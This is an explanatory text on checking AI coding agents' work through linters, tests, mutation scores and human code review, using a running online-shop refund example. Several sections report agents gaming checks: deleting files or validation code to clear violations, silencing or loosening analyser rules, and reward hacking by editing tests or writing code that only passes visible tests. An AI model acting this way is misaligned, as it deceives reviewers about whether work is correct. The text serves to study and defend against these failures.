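An agent can often clear a violation fastest by deleting the code that contains it. In Wynter's experiment, the largest model working alone deleted or emptied a newly added file, or undid a renaming, in 44 of 125 runs. Giving models the checker's findings didn't reliably stop this. Such removals fell to between 0 and 7 runs per model when the checker also reported deleted files as violations. Even then, some repairs kept the file but deleted a function that validated data, because that function needed a forbidden import. At the shop, an agent might make the refund screen pass the architecture test by removing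 the column that shows which orders staff have already refunded.

Agents can also follow an alert that they should ignore. In one set of tasks from Lunghi and colleagues, the server had to accept connections from outside its own machine, which a Semgrep rule warns against. The prompt told the models to put the task first, but they still removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, which made the program unreachable. Human developers who see too many false alarms tend to ignore them, which at least leaves working code unchanged. Teams that send alerts to agents therefore need to filter out those that conflict with the task.

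An incomplete list of findings can also lead a model to fix only the errors listed. One of Wynter's pull requests broke four calls to the same function, but the checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs, the smallest model fixed only that call, although it had fixed all four every time without the checker's findings.

Agents can also silence a warning, which most analysers allow because some warnings are wrong. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes two ways to do this in SonarQube, a widely used analyser. A comment on a line of Java hides every warning about that line. An annotation on a larger block of code hides every violation of the chosen rule within it, including any added later. There is little evidence on how often agents silence warnings without being asked. A team can limit the risk by having continuous integration reject new suppressions unless a person has approved them.

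An agent with access to the linter's settings could weaken the rule itself. Angular Architects' instructions forbid agents to change the architecture settings unless a person asks, and specifically forbid loosening them to satisfy the linter. But an agent might ignore these instructions too. Wynter made the rule files read-only, which is safer. Human approval of changes to these files would also help, but many teams don't look closely. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined agent pull requests that changed both a product's code and the files that control its release or its automatic checks. Between 43.1% and 56.2% of them were merged without human review.

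### Rules that don't fit a pattern, and linters written by agents

Some rules are hard to turn into a pattern. The instruction file for Microsoft's code editor VS Code forbids one component to use another's storage keys, the names under which it saves its data. A list of imports doesn't reveal violations, because the offending code may import nothing unusual. Sharma gives such rules to a language model, which issues a warning for a person to consider but doesn't block the change. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026), about 42% of the architecture decisions that models had trouble judging concerned infrastructure and deployment, and 26% concerned general principles or intentions. The code often didn't contain the information needed to judge them.

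The shop's finance rule, which the agent broke in fault (d), would be easier to enforce. Somebody would first have to tell the team about the rule. The team could then put the 1,000-euro limit in the payment service and use an architecture test to check that every refund goes through that service.

The agent that wrote the code may also have written the linter. Codex wrote OpenAI's custom linters, and AI generated all of Sharma's checks. Nearly all of Sharma's executable checks were syntactically valid, but when people examined 384 of the violations the checks reported, only 83% were real. That sample doesn't measure how many violations the checks missed. An agent that misunderstands a rule could make the same mistake in both the linter and the product, and the faulty code would pass the linter.

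Teams can test a linter as they would any other program. *CheckerBench* (2026), which measures how well agents write security analysers, runs each new analyser on a program with a known flaw and on a version with the flaw fixed. It also rejects analysers that raise too many false alarms. The shop could keep the faulty refund screen and a corrected version as permanent examples, and require its architecture test to reject the first and accept the second. The team would then notice if an agent later loosened the rule, as long as the agent couldn't also change the examples.

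## Unit tests, integration tests and what a passing test proves

An architecture test can stop the refund screen from accessing the payments database, but it can't show whether a customer gets the right refund. Somebody has to run the code and check the result to find that out.

### Where the expected result comes from

A test consists of an input, an expected result and a comparison. For the shop's refund function, the input might be an order for two lamps at 20 euros each, and the expected result would be 40 euros. The testing software runs the function on that order, compares the result with 40 euros and reports a pass if they match.

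A test's expected result should come from something independent of the code, such as the specification or a sum that someone in finance worked out by hand. A developer replacing an old component can use the old version's answers, which preserves its behaviour, including any mistakes. An author can also run the new code, see that it returns 40 and write 40 into the test. That test will show whether a later change alters the answer, but it can't show that 40 was right.

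A test can also be too strict and reject a solution that works as well as the expected one. OpenAI examined coding benchmarks built from open-source projects and found that tests in pull requests can have this problem because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change. For example, a test for the refund screen might require the exact message "Refund sent" and reject a screen that displays "Refund completed".

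A passing test means that the code gave the expected outputs for the chosen inputs under the conditions in which the test ran. People have to judge whether it would also do so for other inputs or under heavier load.

### Unit, integration and end-to-end tests

A unit test runs only one component, so it often finishes in a few milliseconds. If the component depends on something external, such as a database or the card company, the developer usually replaces that dependency with a mock, a simulated version that returns prepared answers. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, and they prevent tests from moving real money.

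An end-to-end test operates the whole product as a user would, for example by opening the refund screen in a browser, ticking three orders and pressing the button. Tests that include more of the system can find faults in how its parts connect. But they are slower and fail more often for unrelated reasons, and when one fails, the developer has less information about where the fault is.

The double payment after a timeout, fault (c), passes one kind of test and fails another. The agent's unit test might work like this:

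1. A mock of the card company ignores the first request and answers the second with "paid".
2. The test asks the code to refund 30 euros.
3. The expected result is two requests and a final status of "refunded".
4. The code produces exactly that, and the test passes.

The mock has no accounts and moves no money, so this test couldn't reveal a second payment. Whoever wrote the test assumed that if no reply arrived, the company hadn't carried out the request.

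An integration test could use a more realistic stand-in for the card company, one that keeps a record of payments:

1. The stand-in pays the first request immediately but holds back its reply for 12 seconds.
2. The test asks the real payment service to refund 30 euros.
3. The expected result is a single payment of 30 euros to the customer.
4. After ten seconds the service sends the refund again, and the stand-in pays again. The test finds 60 euros and fails.

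If the agent then attaches the same reference to both attempts, the stand-in recognises the repeat and the test passes.

The integration test caught the fault because someone thought to make the stand-in reply late and to check the customer's account instead of the status on the screen, not just because it ran more components together. If the stand-in had always replied within half a second, the test would have passed despite the fault. A unit test could also have caught the fault by checking that both requests carried the same reference, but an author who thought of that would probably not have written the faulty code.

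The same is true of the other faults. A test in which the card company refuses a refund would expose fault (b), where staff see a success message anyway. In fault (d), the finance department's approval is missing, and whoever writes a test for that approval has to know the rule.

### Tests written by the agent that wrote the code

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2,168 projects in 2025. Agents added or changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% of commits without traces of an agent.

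Among commits that touched tests, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits. Agents relied almost entirely on mocks in the narrow sense, which check whether the code makes the right calls. Other commits often included "fakes" as well, which are simplified working versions of a component, such as a stand-in that records payments. Hora and Robbes suggest that tests with mocks may be easier to generate but less effective at checking how real components interact, and they advise teams to put guidance on mocking in the agents' instruction files.

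The study detected mocks by searching names in the code for words such as "mock" or "fake". This shows how common mocks are, but not how many were unnecessary. Agents may also have used more mocks because they worked more often on code with outside connections. The comparison is a reason to look at agents' mocks during review, but it doesn't establish that agents overuse them.

A mistaken assumption behind both the code and its test is harder to spot than an unnecessary mock. When the shop's agent wrote the retry, it assumed that no reply from the card company meant the charge had failed, and it assumed the same when it wrote the test a few minutes later. The test passes because the code does what the agent intended, even though the intention was wrong. Human developers have the same problem when they test their own code, which is one reason some companies employ separate testers. But agents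 write tests so easily that a pull request can have 60 passing tests and look thoroughly tested even if all 60 depend on one false assumption.

A passing test may show only that the program didn't crash. Hora and Robbes cite earlier research, which found AI-written tests with no comparison between the program's output and an expected result.

### Coverage and mutation score

Teams commonly judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests, usually counted in lines. The software engineering writer Osmani (2026) mentions coverage above 70% as a possible requirement for merging code in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*. Coverage reliably identifies code that no test has run, but a high figure is less informative, because a test can run a line without checking what the line does.

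Mutation testing checks whether the tests can detect faults. A tool makes copies of the program, plants one small fault in each and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of planted faults that the tests detect, excluding faults that don't change what the program does.

Suppose the shop refunds the price of returned goods and adds the shipping cost only if the product was faulty:

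```
refund(price, quantity, shipping, faulty):
    amount = price * quantity
    if faulty:
        amount = amount + shipping
    return amount
```

The tool inserts ten faults into this function. Three replace the multiplication with addition, subtraction or division. One subtracts the shipping cost instead of adding it. Three change the condition so that the program always adds shipping, never adds it, or adds it only when the product was not faulty. Two make the function return zero or a negative amount. The last swaps the order of price and quantity in the multiplication, which doesn't change the result, so only nine faults count.

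The test input is two faulty lamps at 20 euros each with 5 euros for shipping, and the correct refund is 45 euros. This one order runs every line, so coverage is 100% whatever the test compares:

| What the tests check | Line coverage | Planted faults detected | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund for the faulty lamps is above zero | 100% | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| The refund for the faulty lamps is exactly 45 euros | 100% | 8 of 9 | 89% |
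| The same, plus a refund of exactly 40 euros for lamps that weren't faulty | 100% | 9 of 9 | 100% |

The weak test fails only if the refund is zero or less. A test that checks the exact amount still passes if the code always refunds shipping, because the lamps in the test were faulty and the refund is 45 either way. A second order, with items that aren't faulty, is needed to tell that code from the correct version.

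Mutation testing takes a lot of computing time. If a tool plants 5,000 faults and the tests take a minute to run, one complete measurement takes about 83 hours of machine time, so teams often test only the lines a pull request changes. No tool can always tell which planted faults are harmless, so somebody may have to check the doubtful ones by hand. Even a perfect score on the refund change wouldn't reveal that the agent never wrote a step for the finance department's approval, because the tool can only plant faults in code that exists.

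### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

Even good tests cover only part of what a project wants from a change. Four maintainers of the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Most of the pull requests had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from problems reported to open-source projects.

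Maintainers' decisions vary, so they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. After an adjustment for this, they would still have rejected about half of the AI-written pull requests that passed the tests. Models' average benchmark scores were about 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted share of their work that maintainers would have merged.

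Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests. The maintainers couldn't run tests, and the agents, unlike human contributors, got no chance to revise their work after comments. The models were released between mid-2024 and late 2025, so current agents may do considerably better. Even so, the result means a team can't treat a test score as the share of an agent's changes it could merge.

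Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 364 merged agent pull requests from popular public projects. In 56 of them, a reviewer had visibly asked for changes or made them personally. These changes commonly dealt with missing tests, continuous-integration settings or project conventions, and less often with the code's main function.

Peralta and colleagues also read 353 rejected agent pull requests. Only 126 showed a clear technical failure, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 110 were rejected for process reasons that no test of the code would detect, such as being duplicates or out of date. The rest had no visible reason for rejection.

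### Altered tests and code written only to pass

An agent told to make the tests pass can do so without solving the problem. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes tampering with whatever checks the code, such as a test or its expected result, from writing code that works only for the visible tests. Researchers call both reward hacking because the agent earns the reward, here a passing test, without doing the work the reward was meant to measure.

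Researchers measure how often this happens by giving agents tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. ImpossibleBench, the best-known set, changes the tests for ordinary programming problems so that they contradict the task. Any pass is evidence of cheating. *Truthgate* (2026), which builds on this benchmark, reports that frontier models often pass, especially on tasks taken from real software projects. These results don't directly show how often agents cheat in everyday work, where most tests are right and an honest solution is usually available.

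In *EvilGenie* (2025), every model tested cheated far more often on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, although only nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less. The results don't rule out that cheating has merely moved to harder tasks, since stronger models have less need to cheat on tasks they can solve.

The cheating count also depends on how cheating is defined. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) examines the submitted code for signs of cheating and separately checks whether the agent edited the test files. The two methods can disagree, because an agent may edit a test and still submit honest code. The study counts the edit as cheating regardless of the outcome, but doesn't count reading the tests. In a case from *The Verification Horizon*, an agent acknowledged that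 it mustn't modify the tests, then added a new test file to the project to check a bug. That broke the restriction, but it is less serious than changing a test's expected result.

Written rules alone don't stop agents from cheating on tests. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agent sessions and six frontier models. Each task had one wrong expected value. Every agent was explicitly told not to change or bypass tests, and could stop and explain why the task was impossible. Cheating still emerged and spread among groups of agents. Giving agents a way to report a faulty test is still worthwhile, because otherwise they have no acceptable way to finish.

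Technical limits are more dependable than trusting an agent not to tamper with the tests. Test results usually come from running the tests in the project as the agent left it, and *Truthgate* points out that a cheating agent controls the project's contents. As a remedy, it studies checking agents against a record they can't edit. A team could apply this by running its tests from a protected copy, so that the agent's edits to the tests wouldn't affect the result.

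A complete ban on changing tests would not work, however. If the shop decides to refund shipping on every return, the test in the earlier example has to expect 45 euros instead of 40. A reasonable compromise is for continuous integration to flag every change to an existing test, and for a person to approve that change separately from the code. Teams still need different tests to find code that fits only the visible ones.

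### Independent tests, hidden scenarios and the running product

Tests are more informative if their author works from the specification and hasn't seen the code. At the shop, the support manager could describe what should happen in plain sentences, such as "If the card company replies late, the customer gets one refund." A tester or another agent would turn these into tests before the coding agent starts. This keeps the coding agent's assumptions out of the tests, but any mistake in the specification will still carry over. If both agents use the same model, they may also misread an unclear sentence in the same way, so the support manager should read the expected results herself.

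Osmani approves a specification before the agent starts, and also values tests that store inputs and expected outputs as data. Such tests are useful to Osmani because they don't depend on how the program works inside or which language it's written in.

Teams can also let the agent develop against visible tests, then have continuous integration run further cases stored where the agent can't read them. For refunds, these might include a closed bank account, a late reply and the same order ticked twice. Code written only to satisfy the visible tests will probably fail some of them. Gloaguen and colleagues scored agents this way in their study of instruction files.

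It is hard to decide what to tell the agent after its code fails a hidden scenario. A full report with the input and the expected result reveals the scenario, and the agent can then write code for that case alone. A short description such as "A refund was paid twice after a delayed reply" is probably enough to guide a repair. But every message reveals something, so after many rounds the scenarios are no longer really hidden and the team needs new ones.

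Agents can also use the finished product as well as run tests on it. In OpenAI's project with no handwritten code, people's time for testing had become the bottleneck, so the team made it possible for agents to operate the product. According to Lopopolo, Codex starts a separate copy of the product for each change, works through it in a browser, takes screenshots and reads the logs and performance figures. Engineers can set requirements such as a start-up time below 800 milliseconds, and the agent can measure whether its change meets them. For a reported bug, Codex can record one video of the failure and another after the repair.

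A video gives a reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's description, but the agent may not have tried everything it should have. For example, an agent that clicked through the refund screen would see "refunded" next to each order and might never look at the customer's account, where the second payment would appear. Osmani wants every pull request to include new tests or a demonstration that the change works, and also expects developers to run the application and use the feature themselves.

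### Slow tests, random failures and changes that clash

More tests take more time to run. If the shop's full test suite takes 20 minutes and an agent runs it after each of nine attempted fixes, the agent spends three hours waiting. Teams therefore let agents run only the tests that seem relevant while working, and save the full suite for the merge gate. The smaller set can miss damage in parts of the system that nobody expected the change to affect.

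Some tests, which developers call flaky, fail at random, for instance because a database started slowly or two tests used the same file. If each of 1,000 tests fails this way once in 10,000 runs, almost one pull request in ten will show a false failure. A developer who knows the test is flaky will usually run it again, but an agent may treat the failure as real and change code that was correct.

OpenAI's team often deals with such failures by rerunning the tests instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo justifies this by the number of changes his team makes, since mistakes are easy to correct and waiting would delay too much work, but he adds that it would be irresponsible for a team with fewer changes. Rerunning tests can also let real faults through, a risk he doesn't quantify. If a timing fault makes the tests fail in only one run out of five, the next run will pass four times out of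 five, and the team will then merge the fault because the failure looked like a flaky test.

Two changes can also each pass every test but cause a fault when combined. Suppose one agent changes the payment service to take amounts in cents instead of euros, and updates all the code that uses it. Meanwhile, another agent, working from the earlier code, adds a goodwill payment for late deliveries and sends the amount in euros. The changes are in different files, and each passes all tests against the shared code from before either was merged. After both merge, a customer who should get 30 euros gets 30 cents.

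The number of possible clashes grows much faster than the number of changes. Ten open pull requests form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. Many teams use a merge queue, which puts approved pull requests in order and tests each one together with those ahead of it. This would catch the 30-cent payment if a test checks the amount. But if the tests take 20 minutes and run for one change at a time, the team can merge at most 72 changes a day. Larger teams test several changes together or run tests for different positions in the queue at the same time. When a group fails, they need more runs to find the change responsible.

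### Microsoft's outage in November 2026

Some faults appear only under conditions the tests didn't reproduce. On 12 November 2026, many customers lost access to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, and parts of Teams and other Microsoft 365 services also failed. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, based on the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that handle connections to Exchange Online. The defect existed only in the configuration that Exchange Online used and made servers unresponsive under increased load. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had shifted to the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption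 without the defect. When servers stopped responding, the system automatically moved their traffic to the others, and the failure spread. Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026), based on Microsoft's preliminary report, states that more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive within two hours.

The defect had arrived in a July update, which passed load tests, which check how software copes with heavy use, and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The problem was lock contention, in which parts of a program queue for something that only one of them can use at a time, and it exhausted the servers' processing power and memory. Contention is worse on machines with more processor cores, because more parts of the program run at once and compete. Microsoft's load tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores, and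 the test traffic differed from real traffic, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

The passing tests were accurate for the machines and traffic they covered. A test on the newest servers with realistic traffic might have caught the defect, but more tests of the same kind would not have. A staged release would probably have missed it too, since the update ran everywhere for months before the load was high enough to expose the defect. By then, Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a recent change no longer worked on the update, so engineers had to write a new one to restore the old behaviour.

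In a statement quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*, Microsoft called the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents". The case is therefore evidence about the limits of testing, whoever writes the code. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, expects such hidden faults to multiply as teams release more code that nobody has read carefully, but he admits he can't point to an outage caused by AI-written code.

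## What human reviewers can and cannot find

A human reviewer can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for. In the bulk-refund change, every test can pass despite fault (d), which lets large refunds skip the finance department's approval. A colleague who once had to message finance before refunding 1,500 euros might look at the new screen and ask how finance approves such refunds now.

### What a reviewer does

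When the colleague opens the pull request, she first works out what the change is for from its description and the support manager's request. Then she reads the changed lines and may see that the code ignores the card company's refusal, fault (b). She also has to trace effects outside those lines, such as what the card company does when the same refund arrives twice, fault (c). She judges whether the design fits the rest of the system, so she should be concerned that the screen uses the payments database directly, fault (a). Finally, she asks the author about anything she can't explain and decides whether to approve the change.

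Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025), in *Code Review as Decision-Making*, studied 34 reviews by ten developers at a software company. A researcher sat next to the developers and asked them to think aloud as they worked. The reviewers started by finding out who had written the change, why, and how urgent it was. After that they went back and forth between understanding a piece of code, judging it and deciding what to do next. Reviews took 19 minutes on average and ranged from one minute to 75.

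The researchers compare this to how fire commanders make decisions. A commander usually recognises a situation from experience and takes the first action that seems likely to work, rather than listing all the options. If reviewers work in a similar way, a newcomer is unlikely to notice fault (d), because none of the changed lines looks wrong. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite earlier research which found that developers can need up to a year to become effective reviewers in a new workplace.

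Reviewers also relied on what they knew about the author. One expected the change to include tests because its author had run the company's test framework for years. Reviewers voted in favour in 26 of the 34 reviews, often while asking for corrections, and many said they trusted the author to make them. This trust saves time between colleagues who know each other. When an agent wrote the code, the reviewer has to decide whether to trust the person who gave it the task.

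### Reading time and the size of a change

Long before coding agents, guidelines for formal inspection commonly limited reading to a few hundred lines an hour. At 300 lines an hour, a thousand-line refund change would take more than three hours to read. A reviewer who spent 19 minutes on it would have about one second per line, so she would have to skim it or read only parts of it.

*Working Memory, Code Ordering and Code Review Performance* links the strain of reviewing a large change partly to memory, because the reviewer has to relate separate pieces of code to each other. The double payment can be hard to spot for this reason if the retry is in one file and the code that builds the payment request is in another, since each file looks reasonable by itself. In *The effects of change-decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018) noted that earlier interviews and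 observations had suggested that changes are easier to review when authors split them into logical parts.

Developers knew about these problems but often did little about them. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, cites a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers. Their three biggest challenges in review were getting timely feedback, dealing with the size of changes and understanding why the changes were made. Only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of their code. Reviewers also often argued about minor points and left serious problems unexamined.

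### Experiments on accepting faulty code

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), complex code made reviewers more likely to accept a mistake. The 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected a proposed revision, which was sometimes wrong. Labelling the revision as human or AI work had no statistically supported effect. Participants judged a small revision rather than an agent's whole pull request, so a team can't use the result to estimate what share of an agent's faults its reviewers will miss.

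Presentation also influences reviewers. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), readability was the most prominent reason participants gave both for accepting changes and for rejecting them, though correctness mattered too. Readability matters because colleagues will have to maintain the code, but it may be a poor clue to correctness, since agents usually write tidy code.

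The same goes for code comments. In an experiment with 173 programmers, Li, Treude and Turel (2025), *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, found that AI-written comments affected how much of an AI's solution programmers adopted, whatever their expertise. An agent might write "Retry safely after a timeout" above the shop's faulty retry. That comment would describe what the agent was asked to achieve, but the customer could still get the money twice.

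### What reviewers at Microsoft report

The Microsoft study by Newman and colleagues gives the most detailed account of how AI has changed reviewers' work. The researchers first interviewed 24 developers, all of whom had reviewed code professionally before they started receiving AI-written code. They recruited most of them from two large code repositories by approaching the people who had commented on the most pull requests in the previous six weeks.

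The researchers then ran a survey from 29 July to 21 August 2026. They randomly sampled 50,000 people who had recently commented on code at the company, emailed 28,130 of them and analysed 2,590 responses, some of them incomplete, for a response rate of 9%. To keep the survey short, they showed each person only some of the questions. Questions that asked for a comparison with the time before AI went only to people who remembered it, so between 242 and 322 people answered each one.

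Of the 322 people who answered a question about the focus of their work, 71% agreed that their reviewing had moved towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Of the same group, 56% said they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem.

The interviews suggest two reasons for this move. Automated reviewers now remove many small faults before a person looks at the change, which gives people more time for design. Reviewers also have too much to read to examine everything closely, so they have to choose what to focus on. In the refund change, a reviewer who concentrates on intent is more likely to ask about the finance department but less likely to notice the ignored refusal and the double payment, which are hidden in a few lines of code.

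The survey also asked how often reviewers met particular problems, and whether they met them more or less often than before AI-assisted coding:

| Problem | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
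| A poor explanation cost the reviewer extra time | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| There was too little evidence of testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| The code broke conventions of architecture or style | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 33% | 20% | 47% |

The first six problems became significantly more common. One interviewee said of hurried authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Reviewers reported no significant change in weak evidence of testing or in breaches of convention. They saw fewer descriptions that lacked context, fewer mistakes repeated across pull requests, and fewer authors who left review comments unaddressed.

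The interviewees said the opposite on several of these points, complaining of repeated mistakes, tests that checked nothing useful and descriptions that left out the reason for a change. The researchers had chosen most of the interviewees because they had heavy review loads, and some worked on old code, where AI tools make more mistakes. Conditions may therefore be much worse for the busiest reviewers than the survey averages suggest. Another explanation, from one interviewee, is that AI has increased the number of pull requests that come with a description and tests at all.

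Many reviewers also find review more draining than it used to be. In the survey, 56% said so and 24% disagreed, while 53% said they have less patience and focus for it. This probably makes their reviews worse, since a reviewer with little patience is unlikely to trace a refund through three files.

Review has also lost some of its value for teaching. Among respondents, 62% agreed that their exchanges with authors feel less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. A comment that would once have taught a junior developer something may now go straight into an agent's instructions. "I'm just a pass through back to these LLMs," one interviewee said. Half of respondents found review less useful for learning new ways to code, while 43% agreed and 38% disagreed that it had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase. If the loss of mentoring lasts, teams could eventually have fewer people who know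 rules like the shop's finance limit.

These are impressions from people at one company, and nobody counted the faults they found or missed. Respondents had to remember what review was like before AI, and those annoyed by the change may have been more likely to answer. Reviewers who feel less thorough may still find the faults that matter. But the complaints about size and haste are specific and fit the older research, so they deserve more confidence than a general feeling that review has got worse.

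### Why agents' changes are hard to judge

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. When asked what made AI-written changes harder to approve, 158 of the 225 people who replied described them as harder. The most common reason was that the AI lacked knowledge of the project (41% of those 158). Other reasons included unclear intent (30%) and code that looked right but wasn't (29%).

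Plausible code is a problem because reviewers treat rough code as a warning sign. When a person doesn't fully understand a problem, the code often shows it through awkward names, leftover experiments or a missing test. An agent's code can look clean even when the agent has misunderstood the problem. A developer Newman and colleagues interviewed described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way people view their mail nearly all the time. The team noticed only after merging it.

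Reviewers have more work to do when they can't tell whether a change was intended. If a colleague adds an option to the refund screen, the reviewer can assume that somebody wanted it, but an agent may add one that nobody asked for. One Microsoft interviewee often asks authors whether they meant to include such additions, and they often say no. The team then has to maintain the code for every unnecessary option that gets through review.

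When an agent writes the code, reviewers also lose the author's reputation as a guide to how closely to read. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 78% of practitioners consider a human author's track record when deciding how far to trust a change. For AI-written changes, 58% look instead at the expertise of the person who instructed the AI, and only 32% consider the tool's reputation. But an expert may have checked every line of an agent's work or none of it, and the reviewer usually can't tell which. One Microsoft interviewee now reviews every pull request as closely as he would an intern's.

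Practitioners say they demand more before they approve AI-written code. For human changes, 41% most often consider a change sufficiently checked when tests cover the risky behaviour, compared with 24% for AI-written changes. The share who most often rely on reasoning through the critical cases themselves rises from 29% for human changes to 55% for AI-written ones. If one part remains uncertain and they have no time to check it, 44% would block an AI-written change, while 19% would block a human one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that even when all automatic checks had passed, respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human ones without further explanation. This was true for all eight types of change in the survey, and the gap was widest for refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does. The question about AI always came second, which may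 have exaggerated the difference.

It's less clear that reviewers behave this way in practice, because the AI label made no measurable difference in the experiment by Singh and colleagues. The two kinds of evidence don't strictly conflict, since a reviewer learns much less from a label on one revision than she would know about a real change, such as who submitted it and whether that person can explain it. Still, some respondents may have described how they think they should review.

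Reviewers can be stricter with AI-written code only if they know which code is AI-written. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognise short pieces of machine-generated code without help. Labels can supply this information, but if nearly every change has one, reviewers will probably stop noticing them.

### What public projects show

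Records of reviews avoid the problems of self-report, but they include only what people wrote down. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) draws on 278,790 review conversations about particular lines of code from 300 GitHub projects. People started 6,519 of these conversations when reviewing agent-written code and 116,874 when reviewing human-written code. The conversations about agent-written code had 11.8% more rounds of comments.

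That 11.8% increase amounts to only about a fifth of a round, since conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 rounds. Some of the extra discussion has little to do with the quality of the code. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to move part of its work into a separate pull request and then explained that it couldn't create one.

The comments differed more in content than in number. Questions aimed at understanding the code made up 31% of people's opening comments on human-written code but 17% on agents' code. Reviewers of agents' code were also much more likely to tell the author what to do without asking a question or pointing out a weakness (33% of comments, compared with 12%). This fits the survey by Rahman and colleagues, in which 71% said they ask a human author to clarify difficult logic, while 50% would ask the person behind an AI-written change. Reviewers may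 see little point in asking an agent why it did something. But a question such as "Who approves a refund of 5,000 euros?" is one of the few ways that fault (d) could be found, because it makes someone on the team find out the answer.

Many agent pull requests get no comments. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests from five agents, of which 7,408 had received a comment from a reviewer. Half of Codex's completed pull requests were open for about a minute or less, and 83% of all its pull requests were merged. A reviewer can't read a substantial change in a minute, but the developer who ran the agent may have read it before opening the pull request. Pull requests with clearly structured descriptions got faster responses, but the descriptions may not be the reason, because Codex, which used headings and lists most, also made smaller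 changes.

Review of agents' work may have become more common since then. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026 in the GitHub projects they studied, roughly the same share as for pull requests written by humans. They contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues, which found that individual reviewers approve more and comment less as they get used to agents' work. Both findings could be true if more pull requests have a reviewer but each reviewer looks less closely. Approval records can't confirm this because they don't show how carefully anyone read the code.

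### The remedies reviewers prefer

Newman and colleagues also asked which practices help most, apart from AI review, and let respondents pick two. The most popular choice, at 27%, was expecting authors to review their own changes before submitting them. Giving reviewers more context on the author's intent followed at 26%, and better documentation of unwritten knowledge about the code at 19%. Only 11% chose blocking pull requests above a certain size, even though oversized changes were the most frequent complaint.

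Each of the three favourites would help with different faults in the refund change. A developer who read the agent's code before submitting it might notice that the program ignores a refused refund. A statement of intent, such as "Support staff can refund any number of orders without leaving this screen", could prompt a reviewer to ask whether that includes very large refunds. If the team had written down the 1,000-euro limit, the reviewer wouldn't need to remember it. But documentation can also cause trouble. One interviewee found that agents treated some recorded decisions as strict rules, which the team had never intended.

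In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 48% of practitioners also selected stated intent as one of the most useful things to receive with an AI-written change. A summary of which parts the AI had generated and which a person had edited was selected by 36%, and about a third wanted the submitter to state that they can explain and maintain the change. A submitter can easily say this without having read the code, so a reviewer might learn more by asking them to explain one difficult part.

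A high rating doesn't prove that a practice works. Reviewers may favour self-review partly because it moves work from them to authors. Authors who share their agent's mistaken assumption won't notice it when they review the code. The ranking also favours common practices, since people tend to vote for what they know. Only 12% of respondents had used or seen training or dedicated sessions for sharing knowledge, yet 10% put these among the two most helpful practices. A company could test whether self-review catches faults by requiring it in a random half of its teams and comparing how many faults reach customers from each half.

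## When changes arrive faster than people can review them

Reviewers who feel rushed usually have a queue of other changes waiting. The less spare time a team has, the faster that queue grows, so a team that is keeping up can fall badly behind after a small rise in the number of pull requests.

### A simple model of the review queue

Suppose the online shop has six code reviewers, and each can review five changes a day. The team's capacity, μ, is then 30 changes a day. If λ changes arrive each day, the utilisation, λ/μ, is the share of capacity in use. With 24 arrivals a day, utilisation is 80%.

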